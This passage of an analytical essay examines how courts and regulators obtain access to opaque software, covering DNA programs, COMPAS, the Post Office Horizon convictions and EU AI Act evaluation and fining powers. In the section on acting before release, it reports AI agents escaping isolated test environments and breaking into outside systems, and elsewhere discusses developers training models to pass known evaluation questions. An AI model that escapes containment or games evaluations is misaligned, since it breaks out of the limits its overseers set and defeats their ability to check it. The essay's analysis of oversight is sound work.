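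The US Justice Department made a broader version of the argument when it opposed Rule 707. It cast the only committee vote against the proposal, according to the National Law Review, and in February 2026 it sent the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules a letter calling the rule "a technology-centered solution in search of a problem". The department said there are many ways to validate a machine's output without examining its internal processes in detail, and that courts already admit much output that no witness in court could explain. Examples include toll plaza records of passing cars, hospital monitors' records of vital signs, and copies of suspects' phones made with Cellebrite's software. Every federal appeals court to consider the question has let prosecutors introduce Cellebrite reports without an expert.

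The department also worried about tools that are used in many cases. A crime laboratory that successfully defends its software against one defendant may have to defend it again against the next. If it loses once, anywhere in the country, later defendants will try to hold it to that ruling. The concern is fair, but it also gives laboratories a good reason to pay for one thorough independent evaluation they can use in every case. For now, the department has most of what it wanted. In June 2026 the committee that supervises the drafters sent the rule back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

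The comparison with everyday devices is less convincing. Drivers complain when a toll reader charges the wrong cars, and a nurse who doubts a monitor can take the patient's pulse by hand. But investigators rarely learn for certain whose DNA was in a crime-scene mixture, so a DNA program could have a fault for years without its users noticing.

The department also claimed that nobody can perfectly replicate a machine-learning system's outputs, because the system is continuously learning. But the weights of most deployed systems stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. If a system really did keep changing, its old validation studies would be less reliable evidence of how it performs now, which would weaken the department's own case.

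### How much a jury should discount

Weighing a result requires some idea of how much to discount it. Suppose the DNA program reports a likelihood ratio of $R$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that a fault makes it report a figure that high for someone who did not contribute. If the program almost always detects real contributors, its report is worth a likelihood ratio of about

$$\frac{1}{1/R + \varepsilon}.$$

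If $R$ is one million and $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, the report is worth about 1,000. The 300 error-free comparisons in the earlier example could not rule out a false-inclusion rate of nearly 1%, which would reduce the report's worth to about 100.

A difference in the likelihood ratio could decide the case. If the other evidence puts the odds that the defendant contributed at 1 to 1,000, a likelihood ratio of one million raises them to 1,000 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. A ratio of 100 raises them only to 1 to 10, or about 9%.

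The 1% figure is pessimistic, because a false ratio of a million should be much rarer than a false inclusion of any kind. Still, the report's value depends far more on how well people have tested the program than on the size of the ratio it prints. This partly supports admission, since a ratio of 100 is still useful evidence, which exclusion would discard. However, jurors cannot work out a figure like 100 themselves. A judge who admits the result should at least make the prosecution tell the jury the highest error rate consistent with the validation studies.

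### What three courts accepted instead of the method

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after police linked the car to a drive-by shooting. His pre-sentence report included a COMPAS score that classed him as high-risk, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison. In his case, *Loomis*, he could check the inputs to the score but not their weights, which COMPAS's owner, Northpointe, kept secret.

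The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted two substitutes for access: validation studies from other states, including one in which New York found the tool's accuracy satisfactory, and written warnings. Judges must be warned that the method is secret, that nobody had completed a validation study on Wisconsin offenders, and that some studies raise doubts about how the tool rates minority offenders. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Loomis's sentence stood because the sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS.

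A judge who reads those warnings still doesn't know how much to discount the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, complained that the court itself did not understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked but got few answers. They had also turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief.

*People v. Wakefield* (2022) is the most direct support for Cybergenetics. A jury in Schenectady, New York, convicted John Wakefield of murdering a man who was strangled with a guitar amplifier cord. The state police laboratory could not calculate a statistic for some of the DNA mixtures with its usual methods, so it sent the data to Cybergenetics. The company's TrueAllele software calculated a likelihood ratio of 5.88 billion for the cord. The defence asked for the source code but did not get it.

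New York's highest court upheld the conviction. The defence could cross-examine Perlin, the program's inventor, and read the published papers on its method. The court also relied on validation studies, many of which Perlin had co-written, and on the state forensic commission's approval of the program. Judge Jenny Rivera agreed that the conviction should stand but objected to admitting the results without disclosure of the code. Her objection has some force, because it is much harder for a lawyer to cross-examine the inventor when the defence's own expert has never seen the code.

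*United States v. Gissantaner* (2021) concerned a pistol that police in Battle Creek, Michigan, found in a chest at the house where Daniel Gissantaner lived. His criminal record barred him from having a gun. The laboratory found DNA from three people on the pistol and attributed about 7% of it to him. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 49 million. The trial judge appointed two experts, who disagreed, and then excluded the result.

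A federal appeals court reversed that decision because it thought testing and peer review had shown STRmix to be reliable. The court cited more than 50 published articles. In one large study, STRmix wrongly suggested that just under 1% of people known not to be in a DNA mixture were in it, mostly with low likelihood ratios. Unlike the developer in the DNA case, STRmix's developers let defence experts inspect the code under a confidentiality agreement, although the court's decision did not depend on anyone having done so. *Gissantaner* is therefore good authority for relying on tests, but weaker for admitting a program whose developer refuses all access.

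### What a validation study can miss

A validation study measures average error under the conditions chosen for testing. If the case before the court involves unusual conditions, that average can be badly misleading. In the following invented study of a DNA program, every comparison involves a person who did not contribute to the mixture.

| Type of mixture | Comparisons | False inclusions | Error rate |
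|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,900 | 20 | 0.2% |
| A close relative of the person contributed | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| All | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |

The developer could truthfully say that the program is right 99.5% of the time, but if the defendant's brother handled the weapon, the relevant error rate is 30%. A smaller study with only five comparisons involving relatives would have about a 17% chance ($0.7^5$) of finding no errors among them. A study that included no relatives could not detect the problem, however many ordinary mixtures it tested.

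Gissantaner's small share of the DNA raised this sort of question. In 2016 a panel of scientists advising President Obama found adequate evidence for programs like STRmix on three-person mixtures only if the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. Laboratories later published tests with smaller contributions. Those tests answer the objection if they cover mixtures like the one in the case.

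Averages can also hide which people the errors affect. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The scores were right about equally often for Black and white defendants. But among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 45% of the Black defendants as higher-risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants. Northpointe replied that people with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Both claims can be true, because the two groups had different overall rates of rearrest.

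ProPublica managed this without the secret formula, which supports Cybergenetics' view that outsiders can learn a lot from testing. The Volkswagen scandal also supports it. The company's diesel cars passed US emissions tests because their software detected the test and turned up the pollution controls. Researchers at West Virginia University measured much higher emissions when they drove the cars on ordinary roads, without reading any code.

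In both cases, though, outsiders chose what to test. If tests matter more than code, as Cybergenetics argues, refusing to let the defence expert run the program on her own samples may do more damage than refusing her the code. A court that admits results because of validation studies should be especially unwilling to excuse a refusal to let her test the program.

### The Post Office convictions

The Justice Department's letter listed accounting software among the tools whose output should not need an expert, noting that companies rely on it without checking every figure. English courts took much the same approach to Horizon, the accounting system Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. Horizon recorded sales and cash in branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money and often prosecuted. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more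 than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting based on faulty Horizon evidence, according to the Law Gazette.

Cross-examination and rival experts did not protect Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey. The Post Office accused her of stealing about £74,000. Her defence had its own computer expert, who asked for records of Horizon's faults, and her lawyers tried to have the case stopped because the Post Office had disclosed too little. The prosecution called Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer. Days before the trial in October 2010, Post Office lawyers received his note about a Horizon bug that had affected dozens of branches, but they did not give it to the defence. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

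In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that Jenkins had failed to disclose bugs he knew about and should not give evidence again. The Post Office did not pass this warning on to the people already convicted in its prosecutions. It had also hired the forensic firm Second Sight as an independent evaluator to investigate Horizon, but refused to give it full prosecution files. In 2015 the Post Office dismissed the firm and ended its mediation scheme for subpostmasters, as Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* recounts.

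A civil lawsuit by 555 claimants, led by Alan Bates, finally established what was wrong with Horizon. In the second main judgment in *Bates v Post Office* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times. He also found that the version in use until 2010 was not remotely robust. Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years.

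The Post Office's expert had relied on averages across the millions of monthly branch accounts that Horizon had handled. He calculated that bugs could explain only a tiny part of the claimants' losses. The judge did not accept the calculation, whose assumptions the evidence did not support. Even if it had been right for Horizon as a whole, it would not have shown what caused a particular shortfall in a particular branch.

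The claimants' expert made his case mainly from Fujitsu's log of known errors and its records of individual incidents. The Post Office had at first resisted disclosing the log, arguing that it was irrelevant and that Fujitsu controlled it. Horizon handled most transactions reliably, but that did not make the log unnecessary. Cybergenetics is probably right that source code is often not the most useful thing to request. A defence expert in a DNA case should ask the developer for its list of known bugs before asking for 170,000 lines of code.

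In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others, holding that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* reports that the government had paid more than £1.7 billion in redress by the end of September 2026.

### The presumption that computers work

For most of the Horizon prosecutions, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. Before that, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made a computer record inadmissible unless the prosecution showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Post Office complained that prosecutions might fail on a technicality. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing section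 69, and the repeal took effect in 2000.

The presumption that a program works makes admitting results and weighing them much harder on defendants, who need evidence of a fault before a court will take their doubts seriously. Campaigners argue in Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* that defendants are unlikely to have such evidence without access to the system. A jury told to assume that the program works has little reason to discount its output just because the company refused access.

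In a statement quoted by BCS, the professional body for computing, the Ministry of Justice instead blamed the convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. It doubted that changing the presumption would give more protection against such failures. The Post Office did already have a duty to disclose known bugs, but the presumption also let prosecutors use Horizon's figures without first asking Fujitsu whether the system was working.

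However, restoring section 69 might not help much. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords decided that a store detective familiar with a shop's tills could give the evidence that section 69 required. A Post Office manager could probably have done the same for Horizon.

Cases involving Capture, the accounting software that some branches used before Horizon, give a more direct reason for doubt. In 1997 a consultancy working for one accused subpostmaster, Patricia Owen, found several faults that users would not necessarily notice, but she was still convicted. In March 1998, while section 69 was still in force, a court in Wolverhampton convicted another Capture user, Narinder Aujla, of theft. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, or CCRC, has now sent both cases to the Court of Appeal, partly because of the 1997 report. A defence expert's findings in one trial are of little help to the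 next defendant unless somebody passes them on.

Reform has moved slowly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) invited views on changing the law by 15 April 2025. In September 2026, the government still listed it online as a closed call for evidence, the label it uses before publishing a response.

PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, proposes matching scrutiny to the type of software, with three tiers: complex probabilistic systems, semi-automated tools, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules. It would also move the burden of proof from the defendant to the prosecution and its experts. DNA software would presumably be in the top tier, while a breath-test machine might be in the bottom one. This seems better than restoring section 69 for every computer, because prosecutors would not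 have to prove that a phone had stored a text message correctly before using the message as evidence.

Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. The version published by the UK Parliament would have restored section 69, requiring prosecutors to offer a reasonable demonstration that their hardware and software were reliable. In February 2026 she told the Lords that a lone defendant cannot take on a corporation, "let alone look in the black box", according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The law reform charity JUSTICE also briefed Parliament on admissibility requirements for computer evidence in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026).

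By 10 March the peers were discussing a more limited plan to use the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases run. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, welcomed the government's engagement but said the plan kept the "absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable. In the same debate, recorded by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a computer error could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. The bill became law on 29 April, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026).

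The presumption appears to remain in force in late 2026. Lord Stockwood, a minister, has said that work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. In June the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) agreed that its rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also part of the common law, so removing it would take a court ruling or an Act of Parliament, though new procedural rules could probably make prosecutors disclose more about their software.

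## The case for penalising the company that refuses

The bugs in Horizon became public because 555 people sued the Post Office, long after courts had convicted hundreds of subpostmasters. A regulator that could inspect the software, and fine Fujitsu for refusing, might have found those bugs while the prosecutions were still going on. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had a similar power over AI developers. It can demand access to models like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, and fine a developer that refuses.

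### Why the developer should pay

Excluding the result hurts whoever wanted to use it, and that is often not the party that refused access. A fine penalises the company that controls the system, which could grant access immediately.

A regulator can also penalise a refusal before anyone is hurt. Under EU product-liability law, a product can be presumed defective when its maker withholds evidence, but only once an injured person has sued, which is far too late if a model has already helped someone release a pathogen.

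The regulator also does not have to show prejudice. Under the EU's AI Act, failing to give access is itself a ground for a fine, so the Commission need not prove that the model is dangerous or guess what an evaluation would have found. This avoids the "Catch-22" that defeats many defendants, who must show what is wrong with a program before they may look at it.

Mistakes also do less harm than under a flat bar on reliance. If the Commission fines a developer whose model later proves safe, the company loses some money, but its customers can keep using the model.

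One objection is that some refusals are justified, and a company shouldn't be penalised for protecting a secret that could do serious damage if it leaked. A statute can partly address this by specifying in advance who may request access, what they may see and how they must protect it. The FDA's laboratory rules do this, and the EU has tried to do the same for AI.

### From information requests to fines

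The EU's strongest access powers cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for these models. The official text of the AI Act, on the Commission's website, covers requests for information in *Article 91*, evaluations in *Article 92*, corrective measures in *Article 93* and fines in *Article 101*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the first three powers as a sequence designed to escalate.

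If the Commission is the regulator in the release case, it can start by using Article 91 to request the documents that developers must already keep and any other information it needs to check whether they are obeying the Act. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and the deadline. The Commission would presumably ask for the questions in the developer's dangerous-capability test, the model's answers and the score the developer treated as dangerous. A developer that ignores the request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine.

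Documents show only the tests that the developer chose to run. Under Article 92 the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It may do so for either of two reasons:

- the information it gathered under Article 91 is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act;
- it wants to investigate a systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from one of the most advanced models, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

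Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists biological incidents among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address, so serious help with making a pathogen falls under the second reason. The AI Office could therefore go straight to an evaluation. It can request access through an API (an interface for sending a model queries automatically) or other technical means, including source code. The request must warn the developer about fines for refusing.

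If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated" concern about systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to request measures that reduce the risk. A developer can prevent such a request by blocking the evaluation. But the article also allows the Commission, where "necessary and appropriate", to ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model or restrict its sale, and this provision does not mention an evaluation. If it required one, a developer could avoid the strongest measures by refusing access.

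These are called requests, but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with one. Intent would rarely be hard to show when a developer has turned down a written request that set a deadline.

An evaluator who is refused access has no right to demand any of this. She can report the refusal through the AI Office's complaint tool, and a company that builds the model into its own products has a statutory right to complain, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The Commission then decides whether to act, and if it does, it may appoint someone else to do the testing.

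### What the Commission can ask to see

Article 92 gives little detail on how much access is enough. The details are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

When the Commission demands access, its decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, including a time limit. It may also set minimum technical requirements, such as how many queries the connection can handle. This sounds like a minor detail, but it can determine whether the test is worth running. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can make only 200 attempts has an 18% chance of seeing it even once:

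$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 0.18.$$

With 3,000 attempts the chance is about 95%. A developer that offered 200 queries could say it had cooperated, but the evaluator would probably find nothing.

The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. It can include the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while running. It may also include every level of access that the company gives its own employees. In the release case, the Commission could therefore ask for a version without the safeguards that hide the public model's capabilities, if the developer's own staff can use one.

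Developers must also ensure that no technical or other constraints "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". This requirement is close to the working rule suggested earlier for partial access. It would cover a query limit like the one above, and perhaps a contract term that kept evaluators away from the staff who ran the original test. The regulation has no list of exceptions like the one reported in OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, although a developer could argue that a particular demand goes beyond what the evaluation needs.

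The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. A company that saw the test questions could train its model to pass them, or block those particular questions and leave the underlying capability in place. Logs also help a company trace leaks, so without them the evaluators' own security has to be good.

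### Who counts as independent

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, any earlier evaluations they did for the Commission, and their contracts over at least the previous 12 months with any AI developer, not just the one under investigation. Experts must declare their interests and have adequate security.

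The Commission weighs these criteria rather than treating them as automatic disqualifications, which is sensible because many of the people with the most experience of testing advanced models got it by working with the companies that build them. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI would count against it even in an evaluation of another company's model. If the Commission applied the criteria very strictly, it might be left with independent experts who have never tested a model of this kind.

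The developer can object to an expert in writing, but it has no veto. The Commission may end an appointment if the developer's objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. So a company can't stall an evaluation by objecting to an evaluator merely because it dislikes them, and it has much less influence over who tests its model than when it hires its own assessors.

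### The right to be heard

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The draft implementing regulation had allowed only 14, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The reply can run to 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence. The developer may see the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the complete versions under confidentiality terms. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

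These safeguards answer much of the complaint that penalties are unfair to a company with a good reason for refusing, because the company can explain that reason to the Commission and then to a court. The safeguards also take time. The Commission has five years from the end of a refusal to impose a fine, and each new investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. The company may have replaced the model several times before it is fined.

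### What a fine is worth

The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40 million | €1.2 million | €15 million | 37.5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
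| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion | 3% |

A start-up could therefore lose more than a third of a year's sales, while a very large company could lose at most about 11 days' worth. The ceiling is also a smaller share of current turnover for a company that is growing quickly. If turnover has tripled since last year, the maximum is only 1% of current turnover.

Whether the fine changes a company's mind depends on what it stands to lose from the evaluation. Let $V$ be the value of selling the model, $q$ the chance that an evaluation finds a fault serious enough to stop sales, and $c$ the cost of giving access. Let $F$ be the fine and $p$ the chance that the Commission imposes it. If customers don't mind the refusal, a company that cares only about money will give access when

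$$pF > qV + c.$$

Suppose the company with a turnover of €50 billion has a model worth €3 billion, the evaluation has a 10% chance of stopping sales, and access costs €20 million. Giving access then costs €320 million on average. The maximum fine is €1.5 billion, so the company should cooperate if it thinks refusing carries more than a 21% chance of that fine.

The start-up might have a model worth €200 million to its investors but current sales of only €40 million. With the same 10% chance and an access cost of €1 million, cooperating would cost it €21 million on average. A €15 million fine would cost less even if it were certain to be imposed, so the fine could bankrupt a small company without making refusal more expensive than cooperation.

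Withdrawal from the market is a better threat because the company would lose $V$ itself, so the threat grows with the value of the model. In both examples, a chance of withdrawal just under 11% would make cooperation worthwhile, even without a fine. Supporters of penalties should probably care more about whether the Commission is willing to use Article 93 than about the size of the fines.

Fines are likely to be well below the maximum, particularly for a first refusal. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and keep the fine proportionate. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which typically grow with each day the company refuses, but it expressly grants only a power to fine. Without periodic payments, a company that has already paid a fine has less reason to grant access.

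A fine is also hard to justify when a government has pressed the company to refuse. If the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep models from an EU evaluation, as it reportedly did with AISI, the companies would have to disobey either the White House or the EU. If they refused the EU, the refusal would be intentional, so the Commission could fine them, but it could reasonably lower the fine because of the pressure.

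### Weaker access to high-risk systems

The AI Act has different rules for high-risk systems, which are AI systems for sensitive uses, such as some hiring and policing tools. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these rules. Under Article 74(12), they can have full access to a developer's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, where this is relevant to their work and limited to what they need. Under Article 74(13), in the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they can see source code only if two conditions are met.

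| | General-purpose models | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who can demand access | The Commission | Usually a national authority |
| Source code | If appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation | Only if it is necessary to check the legal requirements, and tests based on the developer's data and documents are exhausted or have proved insufficient |
| Weights and employee-level access | Available | Not mentioned in Article 74 |
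| When the main duties apply | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products |

Making source code a last resort protects secrets, and it fits Cybergenetics' argument that tests usually reveal more than code. The weakness is that the authority has to begin with the developer's own data and documents. If nobody at the company ever tested mixtures of DNA from close relatives, the authority may find no reason in that material to look further.

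DNA software used by a European police force might count as high-risk, because the Act covers some tools that help police evaluate evidence. But Article 74 gives access to the authority, not to the defence expert. The expert could ask the authority to investigate, but the authority must keep what it learns confidential. A defendant might then go to trial without knowing what the official who examined the program had found.

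High-risk systems often run on another company's general-purpose model, so a national authority investigating a hiring tool may need information that only the model's developer has. Article 75(3) lets the authority ask the AI Office to enforce access and supply the relevant information within 30 days, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, which predates the 2026 amendments. Where one company built both the model and the system, the AI Office supervises both and, according to Mondaq, can interview people and inspect the company's premises.

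### American state laws

American states have mostly avoided giving a regulator its own power to test models. Illinois' SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. Because the developer needs the audit, an auditor who is refused access can decline to sign off. This gives the auditor some leverage without any power to search or fine. That leverage is much weaker if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies usually do, because the developer can look for a less demanding one the next year. It is still up to the state to punish a developer that has no audit.

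California legislators tried rewards. Under the original 2025 version of SB 813, private bodies approved by the state's attorney general would certify AI models, and certified developers would get some protection from injury lawsuits. Certification was voluntary. If a developer refused access, the certifying body could withhold the certificate, and the developer would lose that protection but could keep selling. This might appeal to a company that worries about being sued, but a company with something to hide would not apply.

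The 2025 version of AB 1405 regulated auditors. It required them to enrol with a state agency and follow rules on independence and conduct, and it let the public report misconduct. These measures would help customers decide whether to trust an audit, but they gave auditors no right of access to a company that refuses them.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to \$1 million for a first violation and \$3 million for later ones. The act does not entitle an independent evaluator to test a model, so an evaluator who is refused access can do little except tell the state. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum penalty is hundreds of times smaller than the EU's.

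Of these laws, the Illinois audit rule comes closest to helping the evaluator in the release case. But she wanted to test the model before release, and an annual audit could come many months after customers had started using it.

### Relying on the model in the meantime

While the Commission is deciding whether to fine a developer, the large customer in the release case can keep using the model and quoting the announcement that it is safe. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 place duties on developers. Nothing in them, the New York law or the two California bills requires customers, courts or public authorities to disregard a claim that nobody outside the company was allowed to check.

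The Commission can prevent reliance on a model only by stopping its supply. Article 93 provides for withdrawal, and the implementing regulation also allows interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market. To take interim measures, the Commission must have some initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and the matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

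A refusal of access probably meets the first condition, because Article 92 requires developers to provide the access requested. Urgency is harder to show, since the refusal left the evaluator without test results to prove that the model is dangerous. Ideally the Commission would accept other signs of danger, such as rapid improvement on public biology tests or an earlier version that came close to the limit. If it insisted on direct proof, the evaluator would again face the "Catch-22" of needing test results that she can't get without access.

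A developer barred from selling its model would also have good reason to challenge the Commission's power to block the sale in court. The AI Act allows the Commission to adopt detailed rules for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines. Blocking a sale does not obviously fall under either, although the Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model.

If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone may have a copy, and even ordering the developer to recall the model will not get those copies back.

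Customers may not know about a refusal, since the Commission does not have to announce that it has asked for access. The law could deal with this by penalising the developer and, while an access request is overdue, requiring public authorities to ignore the developer's own evidence that the model is safe. They could still use any evidence that it is dangerous. The EPA's rule on industrial chemicals works similarly when a laboratory refuses an inspection.

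### Can the Commission act before release?

Supporters say that penalties work before anyone is harmed, but the EU's powers may not apply that early. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, after a misconfiguration at a testing partner gave them real internet access (KultureGeek, *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA*). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. Lawyers disagree, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

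A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules would not apply during testing unless the model got out and affected the EU market. On that view, the Commission could not demand access to a model that was still inside the company. In the release case, it would have to wait until the model was on sale, too late for the evaluator's test to inform the decision to release it.

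The Act can arguably be read more widely. Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks, including those that arise during development, as KultureGeek points out. It would be odd if the Commission could not check whether they were doing so until development was over. However, the Act also exempts some research, and a company could release a model in the United States but not in Europe, even though a pathogen made with the model's help could still spread to Europe.

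The power would still be useful under the official's reading. If an evaluation in a model's first weeks on sale found a serious danger, the Commission might be able to act before anyone had misused the model.

### Enforcement so far

Until August 2026 the Commission could only ask for cooperation, as it did that spring in talks about voluntary access. It first used its new powers within weeks of gaining them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but the earlier date fits better with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported the requests the same week.

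According to Mondaq, the Commission used some of the requests to ask developers about security, monitoring and independent external evaluations of their models. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not initially say which companies had received the safety questions.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, notes that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, a company does not have to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. Under Article 91, which covers general-purpose models, developers "shall supply" what the Commission asks for, with no separate rule for simple requests. A company that took the title as permission to stay silent would be taking a considerable risk.

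The Commission is also preparing to do its own testing. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was building secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, the AI Office is supported by a panel of 60 independent experts and has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford. The office needs this capacity because a right to inspect a model's weights is of little use without the people and computers to study them.

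In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said publicly that the EU's AI Office had asked companies about "security, external evaluation and monitoring". Reports named OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays Euronews reporting that the office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. This slightly supports compulsory powers, since the companies had already had the chance to disclose enough voluntarily.

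The Commission then asked both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The same newsletter describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to go through every stage of enforcement if necessary, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also urged it to build the capacity to verify what developers say about their own models.

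The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, KultureGeek reported. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* then cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, though perhaps not until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg also noted that proceedings could worsen relations with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

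The Commission had imposed no fines at that point. Bloomberg's sources said the proceedings would concern possible failures to assess risk, not a refusal to let anyone test a model. Even a large fine would therefore not show how the Commission would treat a developer that refused access requested under Article 92.

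## The case for voluntary access with refusals disclosed

The European Commission can now order a developer to give access to a model, but so far it has mostly sent questions. The UK's AISI has no such power, yet the leading developers have let it test many of their models before release. Supporters of voluntary access think the British arrangement works because it is voluntary. They would let developers and evaluators agree on access, and rely on publicity to discourage refusals. They think people who rely on a developer's safety claims should be told when it refuses an evaluator, so that they can judge for themselves.

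### What developers give willingly

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being asked. Talks with Anthropic about its Mythos model, which AISI had already tested, were slower. After four or five meetings, a Commission spokesman would not speculate about whether Anthropic would grant access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

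This comparison is a little unfair to compulsory access, because the Commission could not demand access until August. But it suggests that a developer might want an evaluator with experience handling unreleased models. AISI had been handling them for years, while the Commission's spokesman, when a journalist asked how it would protect a model from theft, promised the necessary precautions but gave no details.

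Willing developers may also give better access. A company under a legal order has reason to hand over only what the order lists, whereas a company that wants to find its own model's faults may lend the evaluator staff who can say where to look. For example, OpenAI gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra to test, and the models that British officials tested lacked the cyber safeguards in the public ones, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*.

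Astra finished AISI's hardest cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about \$50 worth of computing. AISI had expected to use that test for several months. If Parliament had written the test into a statute, the law would have been out of date almost immediately. A legislature can avoid this by leaving the choice of tests to a regulator, as the EU did, but passing the law and bringing it into effect still takes time. The AI Act became law in 2024, two years before the Commission could enforce its access powers.

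### Why publicity might be enough

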